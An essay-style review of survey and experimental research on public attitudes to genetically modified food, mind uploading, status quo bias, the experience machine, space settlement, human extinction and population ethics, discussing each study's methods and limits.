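The question about prohibition is a doubtful test of absolutism, because someone who can't imagine large benefits from modified tomatoes may agree just to register strong opposition. Scott and colleagues also asked about a way of fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% were absolutely opposed to that too. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, gave German supporters of genetic engineering the reverse statement, that it should be allowed however great the risks. Opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters, but the supporters' statement was more demanding, because agreeing with it meant accepting any disaster rather than only giving up benefits.

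Hearing about benefits would not sway people who disregarded consequences. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues had some participants rate ten arguments for genetically modified food, such as preventing blindness among the global poor, before giving their own views. Of these participants, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who gave their views first. The difference may be due to chance, but the analysis included only 337 people, so it could also have missed a real drop of ten points. In a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) report that moral opposition does respond to arguments that address the moral objection directly.

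Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (*What lies beneath*, 2017) doubted that the feeling was disgust, since people call many things disgusting that they merely dislike. They asked 130 students how they would react to seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop. In a separate survey some weeks later, students who had found the events more "disgusting" were more likely to want modified food restricted whatever the benefits, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was the same for feeling "creeped out", but only 0.03 for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. Royzman and colleagues concluded that opponents of modified food are uneasy about a threat they can't clearly identify. Critics answered that nausea is too narrow a measure, because disgust also stops people from touching things that could infect them.

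Whether opposition comes from unease or disgust helps determine whether it reflects bias. Unease about an uncertain threat is close to ordinary caution, but disgust at a harmless food is a poor reason to ban it.

The answer options also affect how much disgust researchers find. In a later experiment with 922 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, some had to choose whether genetic engineering made them angry or disgusted, and 73% of the absolute opponents chose disgusted. Others chose from twelve feelings, and only 7% of absolute opponents picked "grossed out". The rest wrote down whatever was going through their minds, and about 4% of the absolute opponents among them used a word for disgust, while 60% wrote only about harm and risk. So most people who said no benefit could change their minds were nonetheless thinking about consequences.

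In one survey, 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people chose the face that matched their reaction to someone eating modified salmon. About 31% picked a disgusted face and 20% a fearful one, with angry and neutral faces also available. Like most research on modified food, the survey records which feelings accompany opposition, but not whether people oppose the food because it disgusts them or are disgusted because they think it is dangerous.

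### Uploading a mind

Mind uploading would copy the information in a person's brain in enough detail for the mind to run on a computer or in an artificial body. The most commonly discussed method would destroy the brain. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be the same person or only a copy.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. Participants read about a scientist who uploads his own mind using tiny machines, then judged what he had done. The researchers varied whether his heart or his brain stopped, and whether participants learned how the transformation felt to him. According to *Today, Ems Seem Unnatural*, a blog post about the paper, participants' own traits mattered rather than these details.

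People condemned the upload more if they were older, valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Religious people were less approving in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. People were more approving if they knew and enjoyed science fiction or feared death. Surprisingly, those who condemned suicide were also more approving. They may have seen the procedure as a way to survive, since they would presumably have condemned it if they had thought the scientist was killing himself.

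Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that the link with sexual disgust keeps recurring and that his group can't explain it. The researchers could not vary how squeamish people were or whether they grew up on science fiction, so these links don't establish causes. Familiarity with science fiction may make uploading less alarming, or people who like such ideas may seek out the books and films.

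People also have reasons to refuse mind uploading that have nothing to do with disgust. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), 128 people spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and 28% said they would accept surviving as a copy. When participants ranked their top three worries from a list of thirteen, mental abuse or torture scored 95 points, compared with 57 for breaking natural laws. Someone who expects a copy to replace them, or expects the computer's owner to have power over them, can refuse uploading without being biased.

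In an earlier survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload. Thornton and colleagues present the increase as growing acceptance, but the samples were small, the later participants had just watched an hour of stories about uploading, and there was no control group.

### Preferring what already exists

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested whether people favour existing arrangements by asking students to imagine inheriting a large sum and choosing between four investments. Some read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that a large part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students tended to favour an investment more when much of the money was already in it.

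One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone who switches investments feels any advantage of the old one as a loss. People may also expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting. The experiment comes close to isolating a bias, because it removes the cost of switching and people have no sentimental attachment to a treasury bill. A cautious student could still have taken the great-uncle's choice as a hint that he knew something about the investment.

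The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argue that people treat existence itself as a sign of quality. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), they and a colleague found that people considered a galaxy shape more attractive when told it was more common. *Longer Is Better* (2010) reports that people thought more highly of acupuncture if they believed it had a longer history, and liked a painting more if they believed it was older.

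Trusting an old medical practice can be sensible, because long use gives people time to notice harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to how a painting looks. In another experiment, Crandall, Eidelman and colleagues found that Americans supported torturing terrorism suspects more when told that their country had been doing it for decades. Long use is also a poor reason to think torture is right, so the results on torture and paintings are better evidence of bias than the one on acupuncture.

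When Pew asked people how long they wanted to live, and Hornsey and colleagues asked what IQ they wanted, people typically chose figures above today's average. This is some evidence against a simple attachment to the present, since people seem to want more than they have, up to a point.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality.

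But anyone who plugs in also gives up their present life. De Brigard (2010) separated the two by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could stay or leave. He told some nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and some that they were really rich artists in Monaco. Weijers (2014) tested Nozick's original story and several alternatives. In one, a stranger has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and participants say which would be better for him from now on.

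| Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| In reality, offered the machine (Weijers) | 16% |
| In the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 46% |
| In the machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 87% |
| In the machine, really a rich artist (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Stranger who has lived half in each (Weijers) | 55% |

In De Brigard's experiment, 54% of participants chose to leave the simulation when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really prisoners and 50% when told they were really rich. Nearly everyone would have left if contact with reality outweighed everything else. Their starting point seems to matter a great deal. However, the 16% and the 46% who stayed when told nothing about their real life come from different studies with different wording, and some participants may have stayed because they feared what they would find outside.

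The choice to leave for a life they knew nothing about is also evidence for Nozick's view. Attachment to the status quo and fear of the unknown both favoured staying, yet a slight majority chose reality. Some may have been curious, but the result is hard to explain if people care only about pleasant experiences.

Weijers's scenario about a stranger gives the cleanest comparison because neither option is the status quo for him. Weijers also told participants to ignore the effects on the man's family and friends and to assume that the machine worked perfectly. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences had happened in the machine, yet participants split almost evenly between the machine and reality. Status quo bias therefore probably explains part of the refusal in Nozick's version, but many people also value reality for its own sake.

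### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this kind of reversal into a general procedure in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It applies to any proposal that would raise or lower some quantity, such as intelligence or lifespan:

1. Ask whether the proposed change would be bad overall.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether an equal change in the opposite direction would be bad too.
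3. If the answer is yes again, the person is committed to thinking that the present level is about as good as any nearby level. Ask why it should be.
4. If they can't give a good reason, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose scientists offer a drug that would make everyone somewhat more intelligent. An opponent says it would be bad overall, because clever people would be bored by ordinary jobs and would invent more dangerous weapons. The opponent also rejects a drug that would make everyone somewhat less intelligent, because doctors would make more mistakes and fewer people would understand their finances. The opponent then has to explain why human intelligence happens to be at about the best level.

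The opponent might answer that evolution put it there. But evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce when food was scarce, and a larger brain needed more energy and made birth more dangerous. Modern food supplies and medicine have weakened both constraints, so the best level today could well be higher. The opponent might instead answer that the drug could have side effects, or that schools and workplaces would struggle to adapt.

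Bostrom and Ord add a second stage, the double reversal test, for anyone who still objects. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, so the objector agrees that people should take it, and intelligence stays where it was. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then take something to prevent the increase.

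Most opponents would presumably say no. They would then be accepting a higher level of intelligence that nobody chose, along with the bored workers and the weapons. If they still reject the original drug, they need an objection that applies to the drug but not to the disappearing poison. Their real reason might be that they never believed the drug was safe.

The test can show that someone who opposes the drug hasn't given an argument, but it can't show that the drug is a good idea. It also puts opponents at a disadvantage if they have a reason but struggle to express it.

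### In defence of the suspected reactions

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can have good reasons to prefer the present level of something. One is that the change itself may be expensive or dangerous. A country might be slightly better off driving on the other side of the road and still be right not to switch, because it would have to rebuild junctions and some people would die in the confusion. This defence is strongest where the benefit is small, since a difficult decade would seldom outweigh large benefits that lasted for centuries.

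Another reason to prefer the status quo is risk. People know roughly what life is like at present levels of intelligence and lifespan, and some mistakes, such as a harmful genetic change that passes to later generations, would be hard to undo. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown effects can be good as well as bad. That is true, but it doesn't do much to answer the worry when the worst outcomes are permanent and the benefits could be pursued later, after more testing.

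The idea of an evolved balance supports a kind of respect for nature, because the parts of the body depend on one another and changing one can disturb others in unforeseen ways. If a simple change would make people healthier with no drawbacks, it is fair to ask why evolution has not already made it. Sometimes there is a good answer, as with intelligence, or with the appetite for sugar and fat that helped people survive famines and now makes them ill. Researchers can investigate that question, unlike the bare complaint that a technology is unnatural.

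People can also value a particular thing because it exists and they are attached to it. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it can be right to keep something valuable even when something somewhat better could replace it. Parents would not swap their daughter for a slightly healthier and kinder one, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. Nebel (2015) uses this idea to argue that some preferences for the status quo are rational. The reversal test does not account for them because it treats the world as a set of quantities to raise or lower. Someone who loves human beings as they are might object both to replacing them with improved successors and to making them worse.

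This kind of attachment could explain some of De Brigard's results, since a person who learns that their life is a simulation may still love the people they know in it. It can't explain the choices of the investors in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment.

Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, defends disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He calls repugnance in crucial cases "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His examples include father-daughter incest and eating human flesh, which most people are certain are wrong and would still condemn even if they lost every argument about why. In psychology experiments, people likewise go on condemning consensual sex between siblings, or a family eating its dead dog, after the researchers have ruled out any harm. Kass would see people holding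 on to a truth they can't fully explain, while his critics see people looking for reasons to justify a feeling. Both views predict these results, so the experiments can't settle the dispute.

Kass's critics have stronger evidence from history. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), describes how people have used disgust to justify mistreating Jews, women and homosexuals. Kass concedes that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. He himself argued against in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, before it became routine. His essay gives no way to tell in advance whether a new repugnance will prove justified, like the one against incest, or unjustified, like the one against interracial marriage. He still puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss a widespread repugnance, whereas Bostrom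 and Ord put it on those who think the present level can't be improved.

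## Settling space

Pollsters ask whether people expect space settlements, approve of space exploration, want public money spent on it, or would go themselves. The same person can easily say yes to one of these questions and no to another.

In April 2026 NASA sent astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. Days after the flyby, YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026) asked 1,105 American citizens from an opt-in panel all of these questions.

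| Subject | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Will at least some people live permanently in space in 50 years? | 36% likely, 46% unlikely |
| Exploration | Should the US send astronauts to the Moon? | 67% favour, 13% oppose |
| Settlement | Is a colony on the Moon a good or bad idea? | 26% good, 35% bad, 39% not sure |
| Public money | Should government funding of space exploration change? | 28% increase, 40% keep, 17% cut or end |
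| Going oneself | Would you live in a colony on the Moon? | 19% yes, 68% no |

At least 41% of the sample wanted astronauts to go to the Moon but did not call a colony there a good idea. Citing the 67% as support for settling space wrongly counts these people as supporters.

### A steady third expect it

In 2014, Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans expected long-term colonies on other planets within 50 years. In *Americans’ Views of Space*, Kennedy and Tyson (2023) report that 34% expected them by 2073, about the same as in 2018. In June 2026, 35% of registered voters told Napolitan News Service (2026) that colonies on the Moon or Mars were likely within 50 years. The share hardly changed between 2014 and 2026, although the deadline moved from 2064 to 2076 and private companies began flying people to space.

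The share of people who expect humans to settle space depends on how the question is asked. In YouGov's April poll, 36% thought it likely that people would be living permanently on the Moon or another planet in 50 years. When the same people were asked when a permanent Moon colony would exist, only 23% chose a date within 50 years. Some may expect people to settle Mars but not the Moon. Others may think a colony has a fair chance by the 2070s but consider a later date more likely.

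Britons are more doubtful. On the day Artemis II launched, YouGov's *Even if their safe return could be guaranteed* reported that 16% expected to see people living in long-term habitats on the Moon or another planet in their lifetime. The share was 16% or 17% in every age group, even though younger people can expect to live decades longer. Expectations of a Mars landing, however, fell with age, from 60% of those under 25 to 22% of those over 65. Most Britons seem to think settlement is so far off, if it happens at all, that a few more decades of life would not let them see it.

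Public forecasts about space have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Edwards-Levy reviewed nearly 80 years of American polls for CNN in *Would you go to the moon?* (2026). In 1949, 15% thought that people would reach the Moon within 50 years, and the first landing came 20 years later. In 1969, just after that landing, 18% expected people to be living on the Moon by 1990.

### Flights, bases and colonies

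In YouGov's April poll, 52% supported sending astronauts to Mars and 29% were unsure. In a July 2025 CBS News poll, reported in Newswav's *Most Americans favor US returning to moon and going to Mars*, 65% were in favor. The CBS poll probably offered no "not sure" option, since its answers on whether the 1969 landing was worth the effort add up to 100%. If so, that could easily explain the higher support, without any difference in opinion.

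The gap is larger for questions about staying on the Moon. In the same week, 26% of YouGov's sample called a colony a good idea, while 59% of a probability sample of 1,021 adults told Ipsos (2026) that "a long-term presence on the moon" was strategically important for the United States.

The missing "not sure" option could account for about half of this gap. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 43% would have favoured a colony. Ipsos also began its question by saying that China and Russia planned to establish a presence there, which encourages people to think about rivalry. National competition may well matter, since YouGov found that 44% of those who thought American leadership in space very important favoured a colony. But keen followers of spaceflight would probably hold both views anyway.

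A "presence" could be a research station with rotating crews, while a "colony" suggests people who stay and perhaps raise families. Britons seem to distinguish between a station and a settlement, or at least between Earth orbit and the Moon. In a YouGov poll, 31% said a physical presence in space, such as the International Space Station, was of little or no importance to humanity, while 60% said the same of a long-term presence on the Moon.

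### Money and competing goals

Most Americans now think that sending people into space is worth paying for. Ipsos found that 62% thought the benefits outweighed the costs, while 34% thought the opposite. In YouGov's *The 2026 Moon Flyby* (2026), 48% called space missions a good use of taxpayers' money and 22% were unsure. Among people who took a side, support was 65% in the Ipsos survey and 62% in YouGov's. Half of YouGov's respondents had just looked at photographs from the flight, which may have made them more likely to approve of the spending.

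Reminding people of the price lowers support. In a 2003 poll described by Edwards-Levy, support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question included the phrase "spending billions of dollars".

None of these polls asked about paying for a settlement. The closest evidence comes from Pew's 2018 and 2023 surveys, which asked people to rate nine possible goals for NASA. Ipsos asked a similar question about five goals in 2026. The table gives Pew's results for both years, followed by those from Ipsos.

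| Goal | Top priority, 2018 | Top priority, 2023 | Extremely important, 2026 | At least somewhat important, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% | not asked | not asked |
| Monitoring the climate | 63% | 50% | 44% | 90% |
| Developing new technologies | 41% | 35% | 38% | 90% |
| Searching for life and planets that could support it | 31% | 16% | not asked | not asked |
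| Sending astronauts to the Moon | 13% | 12% | 13% | 69% |
| Sending astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | 9% | 59% |

Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars took the last two places in all three surveys. Party affiliation doesn't explain the low ranking. Democrats gave monitoring the climate a much higher priority than Republicans did, but even among Republicans, 30% made it a top priority, compared with 10% for sending astronauts to Mars.

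People can rank a goal low without opposing it. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 45% called sending astronauts to Mars an important but lower priority, and only 8% said NASA should not do it. Including those who called it a top priority, 56% considered it important, close to the 59% in the Ipsos poll.

The goals in these lists also differ from settlement. Pew asked about sending astronauts "to explore" the Moon and Mars. Its item on planets that could support life is closer to settlement, but respondents may have been thinking of alien life, and support for the item fell by half between the surveys. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they could make every one a top priority. Asking them to divide a fixed budget would show how much asteroid monitoring they would give up for a Moon base.

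Asteroid monitoring moved into first place even though the share who made it a top priority fell slightly, because support for climate monitoring fell much further. SpacePolicyOnline's *Pew Poll* (2023) suggests that DART, the NASA mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022, was part of the reason. DART may at most have kept support for asteroid monitoring from falling as much as support for most other goals.

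Public priorities have had limited influence on space spending. According to Scientific American, human spaceflight consistently receives most of the American civilian space budget despite only moderate public support.

### Visiting and staying

Far more Americans say they would visit the Moon than live permanently in space. In YouGov surveys, 47% of Americans and 44% of Britons said they would visit the Moon if their safe return were guaranteed, but 15% of Americans said they would live permanently in space if it became possible and they could afford it. Men were keener than women to visit the Moon in both countries. In Britain, 58% of men and 31% of women said they would go.

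The excitement around Artemis II doesn't seem to have made more people want to live on the Moon. In February, before the flight, YouGov asked 6,268 American adults about living in a Moon colony, and the answers were almost the same as in April. Interest in a trip to the Moon and back may have fallen over a longer period. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service found that 35% of voters would take such a trip, compared with 46% in September 2022.

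YouGov also asked the Britons who refused the trip for their reasons, in their own words. The most common reason, given by 23%, was that they weren't interested. Another 8% saw no point in going, and 6% thought there was nothing to do there. The question specified a safe return, but 8% did not believe it and 7% said they would be frightened anyway. Only 2% said that humanity should fix Earth's problems first.

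Low interest in going is weak evidence that a settlement would lack settlers. In the April poll, 7% of Americans said they would "definitely" live in a Moon colony. If a tenth of them meant it, well over a million adults would be willing to go. But the 7% represents only about 77 people in an opt-in panel, and some members of such panels say yes to almost anything.

### The hopes and conditions of museum visitors

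Polls rarely ask Americans why they want people to settle space. Lykins asked some supporters for *A Human Reaction* (2025), a University of Chicago master's thesis. In April and May 2025, she approached visitors to the space exhibition at a Chicago science museum and asked whether humanity should expand into space. She gave a 17-question survey to 33 people who said yes, or yes on certain conditions. The sample is too small and selective for its percentages to apply to the public, but the survey shows what these supporters hope for and worry about.

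The enthusiasts' curiosity is clearest in the advances they wanted to see in their lifetimes. Lykins gave them nine possible advances to rank and let them leave out any they didn't want. Of the 25 people whose lists she prints, 24 included more robotic probes and telescopes, 13 included a colony on Mars, and only five included an American military base in space. The rivalry that may have raised support in the Ipsos poll therefore seems to have little appeal for them.

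Some visitors connected space with survival. One Englishman wrote that the answers to saving our planet might lie "in the stars" or on another planet. He wanted to expand into space for Earth's sake, not to abandon it. The visitors most certain that humanity was ready also thought living in space could unite people around a common goal. They saw no sense in waiting for Earth's problems to end, because they thought the problems never would.

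Two young women hoped that space would offer society a fresh start. They wanted to escape the present economic and social system rather than a dying planet. In a poll of 2,103 Britons, reported in BBC Science Focus' *One third of British people think we will have to leave Earth*, over a third thought humans would inevitably have to live in space as Earth became less habitable. Asgardia, which calls itself the first space nation, paid for the poll, and respondents who think people will have to leave may not want them to.

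Nine of the visitors thought humanity was not ready to expand, and another twelve said it depended. Many of them mentioned climate change, inequality or conflict. A Dutch man thought people who could not take care of Earth still had a lot to learn. A woman born in the 1990s feared that if only some people could leave, those in power would have less reason to save the planet for everyone else. All of them had given at least conditional support to expansion, so they mostly objected to going too soon or for the wrong reasons.

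Lykins also discusses scholars who criticise the language of frontiers and colonies for carrying old ideas of conquest into space. The visitors who raised this concern focused more on conduct than on language. One woman wrote that "space colonization should not mimic the colonization" of the past, using the disputed word herself. Another denounced colonisation along with pollution and the exploitation of natural resources for profit. A split-ballot experiment comparing the words "colony", "settlement" and "base" would show whether the language puts off the wider public.

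### Questions that pollsters have not asked

These polls barely cover what people should be allowed to do in space. YouGov found that 43% of Americans thought private companies and individuals should be able to build rockets to take people into space, while 33% would leave space travel to governments. It did not ask whether anyone should be free to found a settlement, who should govern it, or whether parents may raise children in a place they did not choose and might not be able to leave.

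The questions also give little detail about the size of a settlement. A respondent who favours living on the Moon might be picturing an outpost of a dozen scientists or a city of a million people. Someone could welcome the outpost and object to the city, or think only a large, self-sufficient settlement would justify the cost.

The largest omission is settlement beyond the solar system, which could eventually involve far more people than the Moon and Mars could hold. The large national polls on space have asked only about places much closer to Earth. Tegmark's online questionnaire asked whether life should spread into the cosmos, but its respondents were self-selected. Another survey asked about spreading to other solar systems, but it had only 403 respondents.

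Lykins included a crewed expedition out of the solar system among her nine advances, and 19 of the 25 visitors chose it, compared with 13 who chose a Mars colony. Present rockets would take tens of thousands of years to reach even the nearest star. The visitors were asked what they wished to see in their own lifetimes, so many were probably expressing a taste for adventure rather than a considered view about where humanity should live. Wanting an expedition also doesn't imply wanting people to settle other solar systems, since an expedition can return home.

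## Human extinction and the number of future people

Settlements around other stars could one day hold far more people than Earth does. If humanity dies out first, none of those people will live. How much worse that makes extinction depends on whether anything is lost when people who would have been happy never exist, a question pollsters rarely ask.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst, so Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% dead or the one between 99% dead and extinction.

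For someone who counts deaths, the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is much bigger than the step from that war to extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, such a war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would add another 80 million deaths. But the war's survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth or elsewhere for millions of years. Extinction would rule that out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a conservative estimate of humanity's potential is 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times the number of people alive now. Someone who counts those lives will find the step from the war to extinction far bigger.

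Parfit took the second view but expected most people to take the first. In the talk *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) describes this expectation as a psychological hypothesis that people will focus on the individuals who suffer and die.

### How the description changes the answer

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested the hypothesis in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced peace with "no catastrophe", left the kind of catastrophe open, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues say that people who chose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

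They randomly gave each participant one version of the outcomes. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students | 71 people committed to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
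| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including a third of the Oxford students who read the first version. The pattern still holds if we count those people as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British figures then become 19% for the first version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the very good future.

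Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, and they wrote the zebra and sterility versions to weaken that focus. More people found extinction uniquely bad in both versions, though the increase for sterility among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. But the versions also differ in other ways. Many people care more about a wild species than about its individual animals, and may not think of humans that way. If everyone became sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it, a harm to living people that 80% sterility would not cause.

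The reminder provides more direct evidence. Participants read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but that extinction would leave no future. The share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries. Many people who read the first version had probably not considered the distant future, or had assumed that civilisation would never recover. Some who read the reminder may have given the answer it seemed to favour, since it emphasised the lost future and left out the billions of deaths. Even so, half of the Britons and three fifths of the Americans thought losing the first 80% was worse than losing the remaining 20%.

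Describing a very good future, with no wars, crime or sadness, raised the share by about another 27 points in both countries. Schubert and colleagues infer that people care how good the lost future would have been. However, participants who read this description were also told that humanity would return to its original size, whereas those who read the reminder were told only that recovery was possible. Testing a version in which humanity is certain to recover, but to a life no better than today's, would show how much of the increase came from the certainty of recovery.

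They also surveyed another 183 Americans without describing the future to them, and the results support the inference. 78% called extinction bad. On average, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). If most people picture an ordinary future when nobody describes one, they will think extinction would destroy less of value than Parfit did.

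### A priority, but seldom the first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked the basic question again in the United States and also in China. Of 143 Chinese participants, 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, compared with 69% and 66% in two American samples. Fewer than one in ten in each sample said it would be good. The Chinese sample is small, and the researchers excluded another 59 people for failing an attention check. They did not ask the Chinese participants to make Parfit's comparison, so the two countries can be compared only on whether people think extinction is bad, not on whether they think it is uniquely bad.

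Americans gave extinction a lower priority when they had to rank it against other issues. In one survey, 63% of 185 people agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, 251 people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its ranks also varied more than those of any other issue, with some people putting it near the top and others near the bottom.

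People can rank extinction sixth and still think it would be terrible, if they consider it unlikely. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Of the Americans, 92% said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This question lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't increase the priority people gave to preventing extinction over other issues. In an experiment with 568 others, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability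 of an event by its consequences. The training didn't change their priorities either, and they thought extinction was less likely than the untrained group did.

The untrained and unprompted groups in the two experiments leaned in opposite directions. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction risks), the average was 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second. People in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. The researchers suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. Those priorities may be hard to change with arguments and still depend on the surrounding questions.

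### Is it good to add happy people?

Parfit's view of extinction relies on the idea that happy future lives have value even if nobody now alive would miss them. Whether they do is a question in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Many philosophers have been drawn to the rival idea that we should be, in Jan Narveson's words, "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Most of them still think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable.

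Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, investigated what ordinary people think in nine experiments with Americans recruited online. They analysed 4,191 sets of answers. (The abstract gives 5,776, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to only 4,776.)

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how much better or worse the world would become if it gained one extremely happy person, or one extremely unhappy person. On a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 much better, the averages were 5.1 for the happy person and 3.1 for the unhappy one. On average, then, participants disagreed with Narveson's view that adding a happy person doesn't make the world better, and they considered adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad.

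A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the research, objected that people might be considering how the new person would affect parents or society. A later experiment with 369 people partly addresses this objection. When the world was empty, so the new person could affect nobody else, people reacted even more strongly, with averages of 5.6 for adding a happy person and 2.4 for adding an unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues also cite a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the prospects of a happy life and a life of suffering were both morally relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was.

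The result may not hold in every situation. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a public review of the paper, Stijn Bruers says he has weak confidence in it because he expects people's views to depend on which other populations they could choose. In a book about the long-term future, the philosopher William MacAskill reported that people treated happiness and misery equally. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* argues that his summary fits only one of the study's questions, and the other experiments did find less equal treatment of the two.

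### Weighing suffering against happiness

Caviola and colleagues asked what percentage of people in a world would have to be happy for its existence to be better than nothing. In the first version, happy people always felt as if they were falling in love and unhappy people as if they were being tortured. The average answer was 76%. Torture may be more intense than love, so a later version described mild feelings and said that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%, which is what someone who gave happiness and unhappiness equal weight would say.

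The researchers conclude that people on average give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness, but their data suggest another explanation. One version of the study, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 to 100, with mild feelings at −1 and 1. On that scale, one extremely happy person balances a hundred mildly unhappy ones, so someone who added up everyone's feelings would be satisfied if about 1% of people were happy. Participants wanted 62%. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy people extremely unhappy, adding up feelings would require more than 99% to be happy, and giving suffering extra weight would raise that figure further. Yet participants accepted 82%. Many of them may simply think a world is good if a clear majority is happy, rather than adding up feelings.

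### Total happiness and average happiness

People who value happy lives could judge a population by its total or average happiness. Only the total gives a reason to want more people who are equally happy. To see which matters to people, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants which of two civilisations they preferred. The civilisations differed only in size, and there were several Earth-like planets available and no overpopulation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

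| Sizes | Everyone happy | Everyone neutral | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants wanted more happy people when the numbers were small and slightly preferred fewer when they reached the billions. People who cared only about average happiness would have answered 4 every time. The median participant said the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, about the population of a large city.

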